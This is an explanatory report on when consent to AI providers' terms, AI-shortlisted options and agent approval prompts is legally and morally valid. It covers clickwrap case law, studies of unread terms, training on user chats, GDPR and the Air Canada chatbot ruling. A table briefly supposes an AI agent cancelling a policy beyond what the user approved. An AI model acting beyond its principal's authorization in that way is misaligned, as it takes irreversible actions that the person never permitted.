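# When Consent to AI Terms, Plans and Options Is Valid and When It Is Only Nominal

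## What consent does, and what can make it fail

Consent is a person's permission for something that others would have no right to do without it. A surgeon may operate because the patient agreed, and a guest may come in because the owner opened the door. Contract law, medicine, criminal law and data protection all depend on consent, and lawyers and philosophers have long argued about when a "yes" gives the permission it appears to give. Artificial intelligence (AI) raises the question again, because people now routinely accept AI providers' terms of use, choose among products or plans that an AI system has selected for them, and approve actions that an AI agent proposes. An AI agent is a system that acts for someone, for example by buying, sending or deleting things. Some of these agreements authorize what follows, while others are little more than a recorded click.

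### A power to change what others may do

*The Moral Magic of Consent* (Hurd, 1996) gave the examples that other writers still use: consent turns a trespass into a dinner party and a theft into a gift. The guest walks through the same door in either case, but the owner's permission removes the guest's duty to stay out. Consent is in this sense a power that a person uses to change what someone else may do.

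Consent can remove a duty without making the act good. Hurd points out that sometimes the act stays wrong and the consent only takes away other people's right that it not happen. She calls this a "stained permission". A customer who understands the risk and tells her broker to leave her house uninsured for a month has permitted something unwise. She cannot complain that the broker acted without permission, but the broker may still have been wrong to go along.

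The power of consent takes several legal forms, which Westen distinguishes in *Some Common Confusions About Consent in Rape Cases* using the jurist Wesley Hohfeld's terms. A promise gives the other party a right and puts a duty on the person who promised. A transfer of property gives the receiver a power to change legal relations with other people. Consent to what would otherwise be a crime or a civil wrong gives the other person only a privilege, which means they no longer have a duty to hold back but have no right to demand anything.

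In an invented example, a woman asks an AI assistant to cut her insurance costs and then consents to three things, with different effects. She accepts the terms set by the assistant's provider, picks one of three policies the assistant shortlists, and approves its request to cancel her old policy. Accepting the terms involves both a promise (to pay a fee, say, or to take disputes to an arbitrator) and a privilege (the provider may now read her documents). Picking a policy leads to a contract with a new insurer. The cancellation request is an approval prompt, in which an agent asks a person to allow or refuse one action before it acts. Her approval gives the assistant the power to end her contract with the old insurer. She is the principal, the person for whom the agent acts.

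In the simple version of the case, she is a healthy adult, everything the assistant tells her is true, nobody hurries her, and she could keep her old policy without penalty. If one of those facts changed, her clicks would look the same but might authorize something quite different.

### What consent is not

Using one word for both the click and its effect causes much confusion. Westen illustrates this with the law on sex with minors. Some jurisdictions say that an underage girl's consent "is no defense", and others say that she is "too young to consent". The legal result is the same, but the first phrase means that she chose and her choice does not count, while the second means that nothing she chose could amount to consent. *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen 2026), a survey of consent across American law, keeps the two apart by using "assent" for the bare fact of agreeing.

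In this report, assent is the outward act of agreeing, such as a click, a signature or a spoken yes, whether or not it is valid. Valid consent is assent given with enough capacity, knowledge and freedom to change what others may do, and authorization is the permission or power it confers. Nominal consent is assent recorded as consent even though the person lacked sufficient capacity, knowledge or freedom.

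Consent also differs from preference. A person can consent to dental work she dreads, and she can want something without having permitted anyone to do it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* mentions future patients who refuse a treatment that a highly reliable algorithm or language model predicts they would be glad to have had. Even if the prediction is right, on the usual view the doctors may not go ahead, because permission comes from the patient's decision, not from an accurate prediction about her. Emergencies are the familiar exception, since nobody can ask an unconscious patient, but that reason doesn't apply to an assistant that can message its user.

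Going along with something is weaker evidence of consent than an explicit yes. A patient who silently holds out her arm for the needle does consent, because everyone in the room understands the gesture. Where no such convention exists, silence shows very little. *The Axiom of Consent* (Farzulla, 2026) lists other reasons why people may not resist a decision: they may have no way out, or objecting may be too burdensome. A company that reads a low opt-out rate as approval of its product overlooks these reasons. Even an explicit yes, if recorded only as a yes-or-no value, doesn't show whether the person was enthusiastic, reluctant or choosing among unacceptable options.

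Trust is harder to separate from consent because it so often leads to it. Trust is an attitude toward a person or a system, and a patient may trust her surgeon completely without having agreed to surgery. Entrusting the decision to the surgeon is a separate act, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, bioethicists usually frown on letting it become a general permission for whatever the doctor considers appropriate. A user who tells an assistant to "just sort out the insurance" has similarly handed over a decision, and it is not obvious how much she has permitted.

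### The conditions, and the legal grounds that test them

Writers on consent differ over details but list much the same conditions. Dougherty (2021), in *Consent*, asks in what respects the person must be informed, free and competent, what she must do to consent, and what determines the scope of her consent, meaning the set of acts she permits. Each condition has a rough counterpart in law.

| Condition | Question | Legal ground on which it may fail | The insurance case with one fact changed |
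|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Was she able to make this decision? | Incapacity, through youth or mental impairment | The user is fourteen |
| Knowledge | Did she know enough about what she was agreeing to? | Misrepresentation (a false statement that leads someone to agree); mistake | The assistant gives the wrong premium |
| Freedom | Could she have refused? | Duress (an improper threat); undue influence (misuse of trust or dependence); partly unconscionability (serious unfairness in the bargain and how it came about) | The provider threatens to delete her files unless she accepts |
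| Act of assent | Did she do something that signaled agreement? | Failure to form a contract, for lack of notice or of a clear act | The terms sit behind a link she had no reason to notice |
| Scope | Does the act fall within what she agreed to? | Lack of authority; limits on purpose in data protection law | The assistant cancels her car policy as well |

Lawyers call the grounds in the first three rows vitiating factors, meaning that the law can set an agreement aside because of how one side obtained it. The other two are different. If there was no act of assent, there is no agreement to set aside. If the assistant went beyond the scope of the woman's consent, her consent may be valid but not cover the act.

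The scope of consent depends on how the parties described the act. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's analysis, one person consents to another's doing something "under a certain description". A patient who agrees to an intimate examination as part of a cancer check has not agreed to the same touching for another purpose. *Can AI be Consentful?* (2025) argues that this condition is especially hard to meet with AI. Data protection law relies on a stated purpose, an identifiable responsible party, a time limit and a way to withdraw, but AI systems are spread across many actors and stages.

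There is disagreement about whether consent requires an outward act. For Hurd, consent is a state of mind, an intention that the other person do the thing, and this is enough to change that person's moral duties. The law may still have practical reasons to demand an outward sign. In Westen's comparison of rape statutes, Canada defined consent as a choice that a person experiences, while Minnesota defined it as words or overt actions that indicate agreement. Medicine generally requires some expression of consent, even if it is only an outstretched arm.

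The dispute matters for AI because software receives only the expression of consent. Suppose the woman taps "approve" believing that the button closes the window. On Hurd's view, she has permitted nothing. Hurd treats separately the question of whether anyone is to blame for relying on the tap, because a person may reasonably believe that someone has consented when she has not.

Consent cannot authorize everything. Simmons (1998) notes in *Consent* that most legal systems will not enforce an agreement to commit a crime or to become a slave, however freely someone made it. One person's consent also does not settle what others owe to outsiders who end up worse off.

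### Void, voidable and the problem of capacity

A void agreement never binds anyone, while a voidable one binds until the wronged party chooses to undo it. The difference determines who has to act, how soon, and whether that party can lose the right to undo the agreement by waiting. This matters a great deal when an agent can act on a yes within seconds. If the woman's approval was only voidable, her old policy is gone until she discovers the problem and acts, which may not be until after a fire. Consent can also be partly invalid. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) says that under India's data protection act, any part of a consent that goes beyond what the stated purpose requires is void "to that extent", and the rest survives.

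Under the general English rule, a contract made by someone without capacity is valid unless the other party knew, or ought to have known, of the incapacity, in which case it is voidable. The rule goes back to *Imperial Loan Co v Stone*, an 1892 case about a man who was insane when he signed a promissory note.

*Dunhill v Burgin* (Hale, 2014), a UK Supreme Court judgment, dealt with a harder case. Ms Dunhill suffered a severe head injury when a motorcycle struck her as she crossed a road. She later settled her claim at court for £12,500. Her new advisers thought the claim was worth over £2 million if the rider was fully liable, and even the rider's side valued it at about £800,000. The trial judge had asked whether she could decide that day whether to accept the offer, and found insufficient proof that she could not.

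Capacity is always relative to a particular decision or activity, and the Supreme Court held that the relevant activity here was conducting the claim she really had, not the much smaller one her lawyers had reduced it to. On the rider's argument, she would have lacked capacity if she had been well advised but had it because she was badly advised. "This cannot be right", Hale wrote. As an exception to the ordinary contract rule, a settlement of litigation needs a court's approval when a party lacks capacity, so this one had no effect even though the rider had no reason to suspect that she lacked it.

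*Dunhill* interprets English rules of court and does not govern insurance shopping, but its reasoning seems to apply there too. An assistant that reduces a difficult question about coverage to three buttons makes choosing easier without making the decision simpler, so a person's ability to press a button is little evidence that she could understand what she was giving up. The "ought to have known" part of the ordinary rule may also matter more with conversational systems, because weeks of conversation might reveal many signs of a customer's confusion, while a web form reveals none. It is an open question how far courts will hold a provider responsible for signs in its chat logs.

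The law presumes that adults have capacity and is rightly cautious about finding otherwise, because a person who loses that status loses more than the ability to make a bad agreement. Bromwich and Millum, in *The Separate Grounds of Competence*, divide competence into two rights: a power to change what others owe you, and a claim against paternalistic interference.

Children are the usual case in practice, and the law uses age as a proxy for their capacity to consent. In California a minor can make a contract much as an adult can but may later "disaffirm" (undo) it. In *Garcia v. Roblox* (2026), a case in the US District Court for the Central District of California, the family of a girl who had used the Roblox gaming platform since she was about nine or ten sued the company, which invoked the arbitration clause in its terms. The court accepted that filing the suit conveyed an intention to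 disaffirm. But the girl had kept playing for months afterward, and the court held that she could not keep the benefits of the contract while rejecting its obligations. It added that her parents' own acceptance made it fair to bind her in any case.

Other cases differ on what a minor must do to avoid arbitration. Wilson Sonsini's *Court Refuses Video Game Company's Arbitration Bid in Minor-Involved Case* describes a boy who disaffirmed his entire user agreement with Electronic Arts and kept his claims out of arbitration. Mondaq's *California Federal Court Holds That Minors Can Be Bound to Arbitration* reports a stricter rule from litigation over Coin Master, a game that asked a minor to confirm that she was over 18. Some clauses let the arbitrator decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration at all, and under this rule a minor who wants a court to rule on such a clause must disaffirm it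 specifically. Few children will know to do this. The right to disaffirm gives children little protection if they can lose it by logging in or by rejecting the contract in the wrong words.

AI companies face the same arguments. MLex's *Character.AI arbitration clause not enforceable against children, parents argue* (2025) reported that parents suing over harm to children from the Character.AI chatbot app said its arbitration clause was "buried" and could not bind minors. In a Texas suit against the app's maker, one minor's claims did return to court because the arbitrator found that they fell outside the arbitration provision, according to Mealey's *Judge Lifts Arbitration Stay In Family's Chatbot Negligence Suit* (2025). That outcome did not depend on the harder question of whether a child has the capacity to agree to such a clause.

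### Valid or not, and better or worse

The law mostly treats consent as either valid or invalid, so a court must decide which it was even when a person was a little confused, half informed or under mild pressure. Moral judgments about the quality of consent vary by degree, both above and below the legal threshold, so one valid consent may deserve far more respect than another. Levinson and Pozen emphasize this mismatch.

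They call the factors that move consent along this scale the conditions of meaningful consent. Suppose X agrees to Y's proposal, Z. Her agreement carries less weight the more Y compelled it. The degree of compulsion depends on any force or threats, the balance of power between X and Y, and whether X could change Z or turn it down for something else. Her agreement also carries less weight the poorer her information was and the less able she was to understand and use it.

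A separate question is whether consent is feasible, meaning that the parties can reach an agreement with bearable effort and expense. They have to find one another, share a goal and agree on a plan for achieving it. Mistrust, misunderstanding and transaction costs all make this harder.

The two sets of conditions often conflict. A provider that explained every clause to every customer, and checked that each had understood, would obtain much more meaningful consent but would probably sign up very few people. According to Levinson and Pozen, lawmakers have responded both by adding rules that protect consent, including the contract defenses in the table above, and by weakening the standard for valid consent in fields that need many agreements, including digital contracting and plea bargaining.

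Some scholars want courts to treat consent openly as a matter of degree. Levinson and Pozen cite several, including Daniel Solove, who proposes a category of "murky consent" for privacy law. The yes-or-no approach has some merit, though, because the old insurer needs to know whether the policy has ended and cannot cancel half of it. A less drastic option is to keep the yes-or-no approach but require more for valid consent when the stakes are higher. Medical ethics already does roughly this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a need for more robust consent as an intervention becomes riskier or more controversial, and as the practitioner has more conflicts of interest and less supervision. By that standard, approving a cancellation that could leave a family without cover requires much more than choosing which policy to read about first, even if the screen offers the same button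 for both.

### How far legal tests can guide

The law is a useful guide to the moral question because courts have settled many disputes in which one side pointed to the other's consent and the other replied that it should not count. The contract scholar Randy Barnett, whom Levinson and Pozen quote, reads the traditional defenses as circumstances that deprive outward consent of its normal moral significance, and therefore of its legal significance. The cases also include details that philosophical examples tend to omit, such as what the other party could have known at the time.

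A court that enforces an agreement has not necessarily found consent in the fuller sense. In the Roblox case, the US District Court for the Central District of California asked whether the sign-up page gave reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms and whether the user unambiguously showed agreement, for example by clicking a button. Under this test, it does not matter whether anyone read or understood the terms. Contract law relies on outward signs because the other party usually has no other evidence of agreement. It also tolerates weak consent so that trade can proceed. In most commercial deals, unlike in medicine, nobody has a legal duty to disclose everything relevant and verify that the buyer understood it. These reasons may well justify holding the woman to her contract with the provider, but they do not show that she knowingly agreed to everything in it.

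The law sometimes treats a person as having chosen something that she did not choose, which Westen calls "imputed" consent. His example is the rule, still in effect in some jurisdictions when he wrote, that a woman consents to future sex with her husband by marrying him. Branches of law also disagree on how much freedom a choice requires. Hurd argued for a single standard, under which consent should fail under exactly the conditions, such as insanity or duress, that would excuse a wrongdoer from blame. McJunkin (2026), in *Consent & Causation*, finds two standards in criminal law. Rape law treats a choice to consent as autonomous enough even when threats, fraud or mental impairment produced it, while the doctrine of proximate causation, which settles who is responsible for a result, treats choices made under the same influences as not autonomous enough.

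The law can also be too strict. A sixteen-year-old may be able to undo a fair bargain that she fully understood, even though nobody wronged her.

The same click can meet one legal standard for consent but not another. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) explains that the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation requires consent to be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. India's data protection act has similar requirements, and under that act a company generally needs new consent to use personal data for a new purpose, including model training. So the woman's acceptance of the terms might bind her to an arbitration clause without allowing the provider to train a model on her insurance documents.

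## Accepting terms that nobody reads

The woman in the insurance example probably accepted her assistant's terms without opening them, as nearly everyone does. That fact alone would not help her in an American court. Courts judge assent objectively, by what her conduct would lead a reasonable person on the other side to believe, and mostly ignore what she was thinking. They hold people to contracts they signed without reading, and they have extended this "duty to read" from paper to screens.

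### How a click binds

The duty to read has an exception for documents that don't look like contracts and whose terms nobody pointed out. The Second Circuit, a federal appeals court in New York, applied it to the web in *Specht v. Netscape Communications Corp.* (2002). Netscape, which made an early web browser, invited people to download a free add-on. Users later sued, alleging that the add-on reported their downloads to the company, and Netscape replied that its license required arbitration. The page mentioned the license only below the download button, where users had to scroll down to see it. The court held that clicking "Download" did not signal assent to the license, because nothing had made clear that clicking meant agreeing to it.

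The same users had also installed Netscape's browser, which displayed its own license and would not install until they clicked "Yes". They expressly agreed to that license, but it covered the browser and did not mention the add-on.

California law governs many of these disputes, and courts applying it use the test from the Roblox case, which requires conspicuous notice of the terms and then an unambiguous act of agreement. In *Chabolla v. ClassPass* (2025), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, sorted online agreements into four types.

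| Type | What the user does | How courts usually respond |
|---|---|---|
| Browsewrap | Uses a site that has terms somewhere on it | Refuse to enforce the terms |
| Sign-in wrap | Clicks a button such as "Continue" near a link to the terms | Enforce them if the notice and the act were both clear enough |
| Clickwrap | Clicks "I agree", or ticks a box, when the site presents its terms | Enforce them |
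| Scrollwrap | Scrolls through the full terms before the site lets her agree | Usually enforce them |

Katherine Chabolla bought a trial subscription to ClassPass, which sells access to gyms. She sued when the company resumed charging her after the pandemic closures, and ClassPass invoked the arbitration clause in its terms. She had signed up through three screens that linked to those terms in small type. On the first, the notice was below a "Sign up with Facebook" button, where someone entering an email address had little reason to look. Under the notice on the second, she would agree "by signing up", but the only button was labelled "Continue". On the third, the words "I agree to the Terms of Use" appeared above a button labelled "Redeem now", close to a line about gift cards. The majority found all three notices faulty and held that together they did not create a contract.

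Judge Bybee dissented. Chabolla had typed in her card number and clicked through three notices, and he thought any sensible user would have understood that terms applied. He also complained that the decision would force internet companies to change designs the same court had approved.

Small differences in design decide these cases. Less than two months later, the Ninth Circuit applied the same test in *Godun v. JustAnswer* (2025) and again found no contract. But *Remember When the Ninth Circuit Rejected Classpass' TOS Formation* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, describes a case that another ClassPass customer, Blackburn, lost. She had seen a different version of the sign-up screen, with a heading that made clear she was signing up, and had logged in through Facebook.

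The majority in *Chabolla* noted that a sentence such as "By clicking the Continue button, you agree to the Terms & Conditions" would cure the kind of defect it found on the later screens. Chabolla would have known no more about arbitration with that sentence than without it. The test usefully protects people from agreeing by accident, but that is all it does. When an AI agent clicks the button, the user may not even see the notice.

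### How rarely people read

*Does Anyone Read the Fine Print* (Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen, 2009) used a month of browsing records to measure how often people read software licenses. The records came from American households that had let a research company track every page they opened. They covered 45,091 households that visited the sites of 66 software companies, all of which posted their licenses online. Shoppers made 120,545 visits to the software retailers among these companies, and someone opened a license for at least one second in 55 of those visits, or about one in 2,200.

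Stricter definitions of a "shopper" raised the share who opened a license to at most about two in a thousand. Even those few can't have read much of it, because the median time on the page was 29 seconds and a typical license would have taken eight to ten minutes to read. In the version that Bakos and colleagues published in 2014, which covered 90 companies, the rate was again one or two readers per thousand.

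The 2009 sample left out companies that made buyers click "I agree" at checkout, so it shows what people do when they can ignore the license entirely. *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch, 2016) tested whether people pay more attention when a site asks them to agree, by inviting 543 undergraduates to join a fictitious social network called NameDrop. 74% accepted its privacy policy without opening it. Every participant then had to go through the terms of service, and they spent an average of 51 seconds on a text that takes about 16 minutes to read. The terms allowed NameDrop to share data with the US National Security Agency and with employers, and required users to give up their first-born child as payment. 93% of participants accepted the terms, and 98% missed these clauses.

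Obar and Oeldorf-Hirsch (2022), in *Older Adults and "the Biggest Lie on the Internet"*, repeated the experiment with 500 Americans aged 50 or over. People in this age group often say they read policies, as 65% did in one survey the paper cites. But 77.6% of the participants skipped the privacy policy, and 83.4% accepted terms that demanded a kidney or another "redundant organ".

The NameDrop figures probably overstate how careless people are when something is at stake. The older participants, for example, were paid survey-takers who believed they were evaluating a site before its launch and could have their accounts deleted afterward. Some may have judged, correctly, that nothing they clicked would matter. The browsing records come from shoppers on real sites, some of whom were about to spend money, so they don't have this weakness, and they show even less reading.

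It is less clear whether reading changes what people do. In the first NameDrop study, those who refused the terms had spent 90 seconds longer on them than those who accepted, but people who were already suspicious may have read more. *Does Contract Disclosure Matter* (Marotta-Wurgler 2012) found that software shoppers who read a license were equally likely to buy whether or not it was one-sided, and that displaying the license more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. So the clearer notices that *Chabolla* encourages will probably make more contracts enforceable without informing many more customers. Levinson and Pozen argue that, across the law, reforms to the consent rules themselves will typically fail to protect vulnerable parties.

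### Does an unread yes count?

The argument that people do not consent to unread terms has three premises and a conclusion.

1. To consent validly to a term, a person must know at least roughly what it allows or requires.
2. Someone who has not read a document, or learned its contents in some other way, does not know this.
3. Almost nobody who accepts online terms has read them or learned their contents in some other way.
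4. So almost nobody who accepts online terms validly consents to most of what is in them.

The studies strongly support the part of premise 3 about reading. They provide less evidence about other ways of learning the terms, and people learn a fair amount from news reports and services they have used before. Most subscribers know that a subscription renews automatically, but few could say which state's courts would hear a dispute or what the provider may do with their files.

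Defenders of standard terms mostly attack premise 1. The American contract scholar Karl Llewellyn conceded in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960) that customers don't specifically assent to the small print. In his view, they agree specifically to the few points they bargained over and to the general type of deal, and they give a "blanket assent" to the rest of the form, as long as it is not unreasonable or indecent and does not undercut the terms they bargained for. Bakos and colleagues describe this as the law's position on buyers who haven't read the terms.

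Randy Barnett's *Consenting to Form Contracts* (2002) compares clicking "I agree" to promising to do whatever a sealed envelope requires. The promise is real even though the person making it doesn't know what is inside. She has decided that finding out isn't worth her time and has accepted the risk. Barnett adds a limit much like Llewellyn's. The promise doesn't cover a term that nobody in her position would have thought the envelope could contain.

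Both arguments have force, because people do authorize things they know only under a loose description. A diner who asks for the chef's choice has agreed to fish if the chef serves fish. If someone who clicks "I agree" is likewise agreeing to something like "the usual terms for this kind of service", then not reading the terms limits what she has consented to but does not invalidate her consent. This fits the NameDrop results well. Nobody thinks the students owed the company a child, but it would be reasonable to hold them to a rule against posting spam.

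Margaret Jane Radin rejects this defense in *Boilerplate* (2013). She argues that a person who doesn't know she is giving up a right has not chosen to give it up, and that "blanket assent" stretches the idea of agreement to cover cases where there was none. This is a particular problem for the envelope comparison, because Barnett's promisor knows that she is taking a gamble, whereas many users click out of habit and never consider that they might be losing anything. Radin's second objection is political, and it would apply even if every customer had read the terms. A company that puts the same waiver in front of millions of people can in effect cancel rights that a legislature meant everyone to have, such as access to a court.

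Radin seems right that clicking out of habit is a poor example of a choice. But her first objection is much weaker for terms that customers would expect anyway, and no mass market could work if customers had to consider each of those terms separately. The bigger problem for Llewellyn and Barnett is deciding which terms are expected. If every company adopts a harsh term, the term becomes usual, and a court that asks what customers should have expected may find that they agreed to it.

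Economists argue that an "informed minority" of buyers can protect the rest. If enough buyers read the terms and go elsewhere when they dislike them, sellers who can't tell readers from non-readers must offer everyone decent terms. In one example from the best-known model, by Alan Schwartz and Louis Wilde, about a third of buyers must be informed. Bakos and colleagues found that at most 0.2% read the terms. They estimated that a software seller would do better to lose all of those readers than to offer one extra benefit, maintenance and support, and that this would probably hold with ten times as many readers. They also point out that concern for reputation may still restrain sellers. If it does, that shows only that holding customers to the terms is fair, not that the customers agreed to them.

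Someone who clicks "I agree" without reading the terms has authorized the main transaction and the ordinary terms that go with it. Her click does little to authorize terms that would surprise her. Courts refuse to enforce some of the worst of these terms, in part through the doctrine of unconscionability, but many are not bad enough for a court to reject.

### What AI providers' terms contain

King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025. All six companies appeared to train their models on users' chats by default, and four appeared to include children's chats in that training. Most, but not all, let users opt out. Some kept the chats indefinitely. The rules were also hard to find because each company spread them over several documents, at least six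 in OpenAI's case.

Training on chats is a difficult case for blanket assent. The practice is usual if all six companies do it, but users may not expect or understand it. *Beyond PII* (2025) cites a study by Malki and colleagues, which found that many users were mistaken about what opting out of training or deleting their data would achieve. Training also goes beyond the deal that users believe they are making. The woman with the insurance documents must let the provider process them so that the assistant can compare her policies. Using them to build a product for other customers is a separate benefit to the provider, and she could get her answer without it. An unread clause gives the provider weak authority for this use, and a default setting that she never saw gives it even less.

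Surveys suggest that providers should be cautious about inferring agreement from use. Participants in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) were unwilling to give chatbots access to their emails, search history or devices in return for better service, even a subscription worth $200 a month. Yet many had discussed their health or finances with ChatGPT. A company could take this behavior as evidence of what they really accept, but they may equally have wanted help and not thought about where the text would go.

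*Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examines the contract terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini and Le Chat, as presented to consumers in the European Union in November 2025. None of the terms clearly described what the service would do, and all disclaimed any assurance of quality. All made users responsible for outputs that broke the provider's rules, although users have no control over how the model works. All also let the provider change the terms, typically giving users 30 days to accept the new version or leave.

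Changes made after sign-up strain the idea of blanket assent further, because users can't read terms that haven't been written yet. For example, the social network X, which also offers AI features, summarized changes that would take effect on October 9 in *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), dated September 9. Most disputes with users outside Europe would go to Texas courts, and users would waive jury trials where the law permits. Anyone who continued to use X's products on or after October 9 would be agreeing to the new terms by doing so.

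Whether this binds a user in an American court depends on the same two elements, notice and an act. X told users in its notice that they "may also see a notification" in the app. According to X Corp.'s *California Terms of Service Report*, the company put a banner on its terms pages and showed users a prompt in the app for its 2024 update. A prompt like that could well be conspicuous enough. A notice posted only on a website would probably not be. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), the Ninth Circuit refused to hold a telephone customer to new terms that his provider had merely posted online.

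The act of continuing to use the app is the weaker element. A user who opens it on October 9 is doing what she did on October 8, so we can't tell from her conduct whether she agreed or acted out of habit. If she has seen a clear notice, a court may still treat her continued use as acceptance. As evidence of consent in any fuller sense, though, it is about as weak as the low opt-out rates discussed earlier. She may also have years of contacts and posts on the service, which make it hard to leave.

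One of the October changes concerns AI agents directly. The January 2026 version of X's terms, recorded by ConductAtlas (2026), a site that tracks such documents, made users responsible for their content, including prompts and outputs. According to the September notice, the new terms better reflect that users are responsible for their use of the service, "including features that perform autonomous actions on your behalf".

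As anyone would expect, a user who tells an automated feature to post a particular joke every morning is responsible for that joke. But suppose the feature misreads an instruction and sends an insulting message to her employer. Read broadly, the clause makes her responsible for that too, although X built the feature and she had no way to check how often it goes wrong. Blanket assent probably does not extend that far, because the clause would shift responsibility for the provider's errors to the person least able to prevent them. In any case, the clause can only settle matters between X and its user, because the employer has not agreed to it.

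### The European standard for personal data

European data protection law requires more than a conspicuous link. Under Article 4(11) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and a person must give it by a statement or "a clear affirmative action". Under Article 7, the company must be able to prove that the person consented. If it asks for consent in a document that deals with other matters, it must keep the request clearly distinguishable from the rest and use plain language. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Anyone judging whether consent was free must consider whether the company made its service conditional on data use that isn't necessary for the service, which is the issue behind "pay or consent" offers.

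The Court of Justice of the European Union applied the definition in its 2019 *Planet49* ruling. Planet49 ran an online lottery in Germany, and its entry page had a pre-ticked box that allowed the company to place advertising cookies on the entrant's device. The court held that leaving the box ticked was not consent, because there was no way to tell whether a person who did so had agreed. She might not have read the text beside the box or even noticed the box.

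This is almost the reverse of the American approach. In *Chabolla*, it would not have mattered whether the customer had read anything if the notice had been good and the button clear, whereas the court in *Planet49* treated the chance that the customer had read nothing as a reason to find no consent. The difference has limits, though, because the GDPR requires a company to provide the information, but nobody checks that the person takes it in. Someone who ticks an empty box without reading the sentence next to it has performed a clear affirmative action, and her consent would probably be legally valid. The reading studies suggest that many people who tick such boxes know little more than Chabolla did.

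A setting that allows training unless the user turns it off works much like the pre-ticked box in *Planet49*, so it could hardly count as consent under the GDPR. The training may still be legal because, as King and colleagues note, consent is only one of the grounds on which a company may process personal data. Another is "legitimate interest", which requires the company to weigh its purposes against the user's interests and rights, and gives the user a right to object. A provider that relies on this ground is claiming that it doesn't need the user's permission. It may be right, but then it should not also tell users or the public that users agreed.

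### Whether consent to training can be specific and revocable

A provider that asks for consent to training with a separate question and an unticked box can make the request reasonably specific. It can state which chats and files it will use, whether employees will read them, how long it will keep them and what kind of model it will train. "To improve our services" gives none of these details, and King and colleagues found that developers' policies often lacked essential information about their practices. The provider can't list everything that people will later do with a general-purpose model, so it would have to ask for consent to the training itself, with a fair warning that the uses are open-ended.

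Even if the request is well drafted, the woman can consent only for herself, not for her husband, whose name and illness may appear in her insurance documents.

Revoking consent is harder. Training gradually adjusts a very large number of numerical values in the model in response to text, so the model usually contains no separate record of one person's chats that an engineer could delete. The provider can erase its stored copy and leave the chats out of the next training run. To remove their influence from an existing model, it would have to retrain the model without them, at great expense, or use a cheaper "machine unlearning" technique, which only approximates that result and whose success is difficult to verify.

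Under Article 7 of the GDPR, withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so training that rested on valid consent remains lawful after the person changes her mind. Whether her withdrawal affects the finished model is less settled. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, and the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, concluded in December 2024 that a model trained on personal data does not always count as anonymous. If it isn't anonymous, the provider may still be processing her data by keeping and running the model, and her withdrawal might then apply to that processing too.

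Regulators can order more drastic remedies. By 2025, the US Federal Trade Commission had required three companies that trained AI systems on personal information to delete the data and the algorithms, according to King and colleagues, though it had not taken such action against a large developer of language models. Those orders enforced the law against companies, and it is hard to imagine a provider destroying a model that millions of people use because one customer withdrew her consent.

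A person can withdraw consent to future training, but she usually can't get her data back out of a model that has already learned from it. This alone does not make her consent invalid, since people validly consent to irreversible tattoos and operations, but they do need to know that the result is permanent. The statement "you can change this setting at any time" next to the consent box is true of the setting, but many users will take it to mean that they can undo the training.

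## False statements, omissions and mistakes

A provider that says "you can change this setting at any time" may mislead users even though the statement is true, because they may assume that changing the setting removes their chats from a finished model. The law has clearer rules for a provider that falsely tells users they can remove those chats.

### When a false statement undoes an agreement

American courts often take the rule from the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* (1981), an influential summary of contract law by the American Law Institute. Under the *Restatement*, a misrepresentation makes a contract voidable if:

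1. one party asserted something that did not match the facts;
2. the assertion was either fraudulent or material;
3. it induced the other party to agree, meaning that it contributed substantially to her decision; and
4. she was justified in relying on it.

A statement is material if it would probably lead a reasonable person to agree, or if the speaker knew it would probably lead this particular person to agree.

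The "or" in the second condition is the important word for AI. Fraud depends on the speaker's state of mind, but a material falsehood can undo a contract even if the speaker honestly believed it. English law has a similar rule. In *Redgrave v Hurd* (1881), a solicitor sold his house along with a share in his practice, which he said brought in about £300 a year. The practice was almost worthless. The buyer could have discovered this from papers the seller offered him, but he didn't study them. The Court of Appeal released the buyer from the purchase without proof of fraud, and held that his failure to check did not give the seller a defense.

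A company can't keep a contract in force by showing that its AI system never meant to deceive anyone. The lack of intent is relevant to a claim for damages for fraud, where a plaintiff usually has to prove that the defendant knew the statement was false. Gervais and Nay (2026) argue in *The Phantom Agent* that a company's decision to use software to make contracts supplies whatever intent contract law requires.

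### The Air Canada chatbot

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, dealt with a chatbot's false statement. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022. According to the chatbot on Air Canada's website, travelers could claim a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already flown. Moffatt bought two flights for $1,630.36 and applied for the reduced fare within days. The airline refused because its policy, stated on a page the chatbot had linked to, excluded claims made after travel.

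Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot. The chatbot's link to another page of the site did not excuse the airline, because customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, that Moffatt had reasonably relied on it, and that Moffatt would not otherwise have flown at the last minute for full fare. It awarded $650.88, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the discounted flights would have cost.

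Other courts don't have to follow this decision, and it is narrower than many people assume. Moffatt's claim was for negligent misrepresentation, which requires carelessness and leads to compensation. The tribunal did not undo the ticket contract, and doing so would have been little use to Moffatt, who had already flown. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never produced them, so a company that produced a clear disclaimer might do better.

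### An assistant that misdescribes a policy

Suppose the woman in the insurance example lives near a river and tells her assistant that she will switch only if the new policy covers floods. The assistant wrongly says that it does, and she switches.

If the assistant belongs to the new insurer, she has a good case for undoing the contract, because the statement was false and material and she agreed because of it. But undoing the contract only gets her premium back. If her house has already flooded, she needs the money the promised policy would have paid, so a claim for compensation like Moffatt's is worth much more to her.

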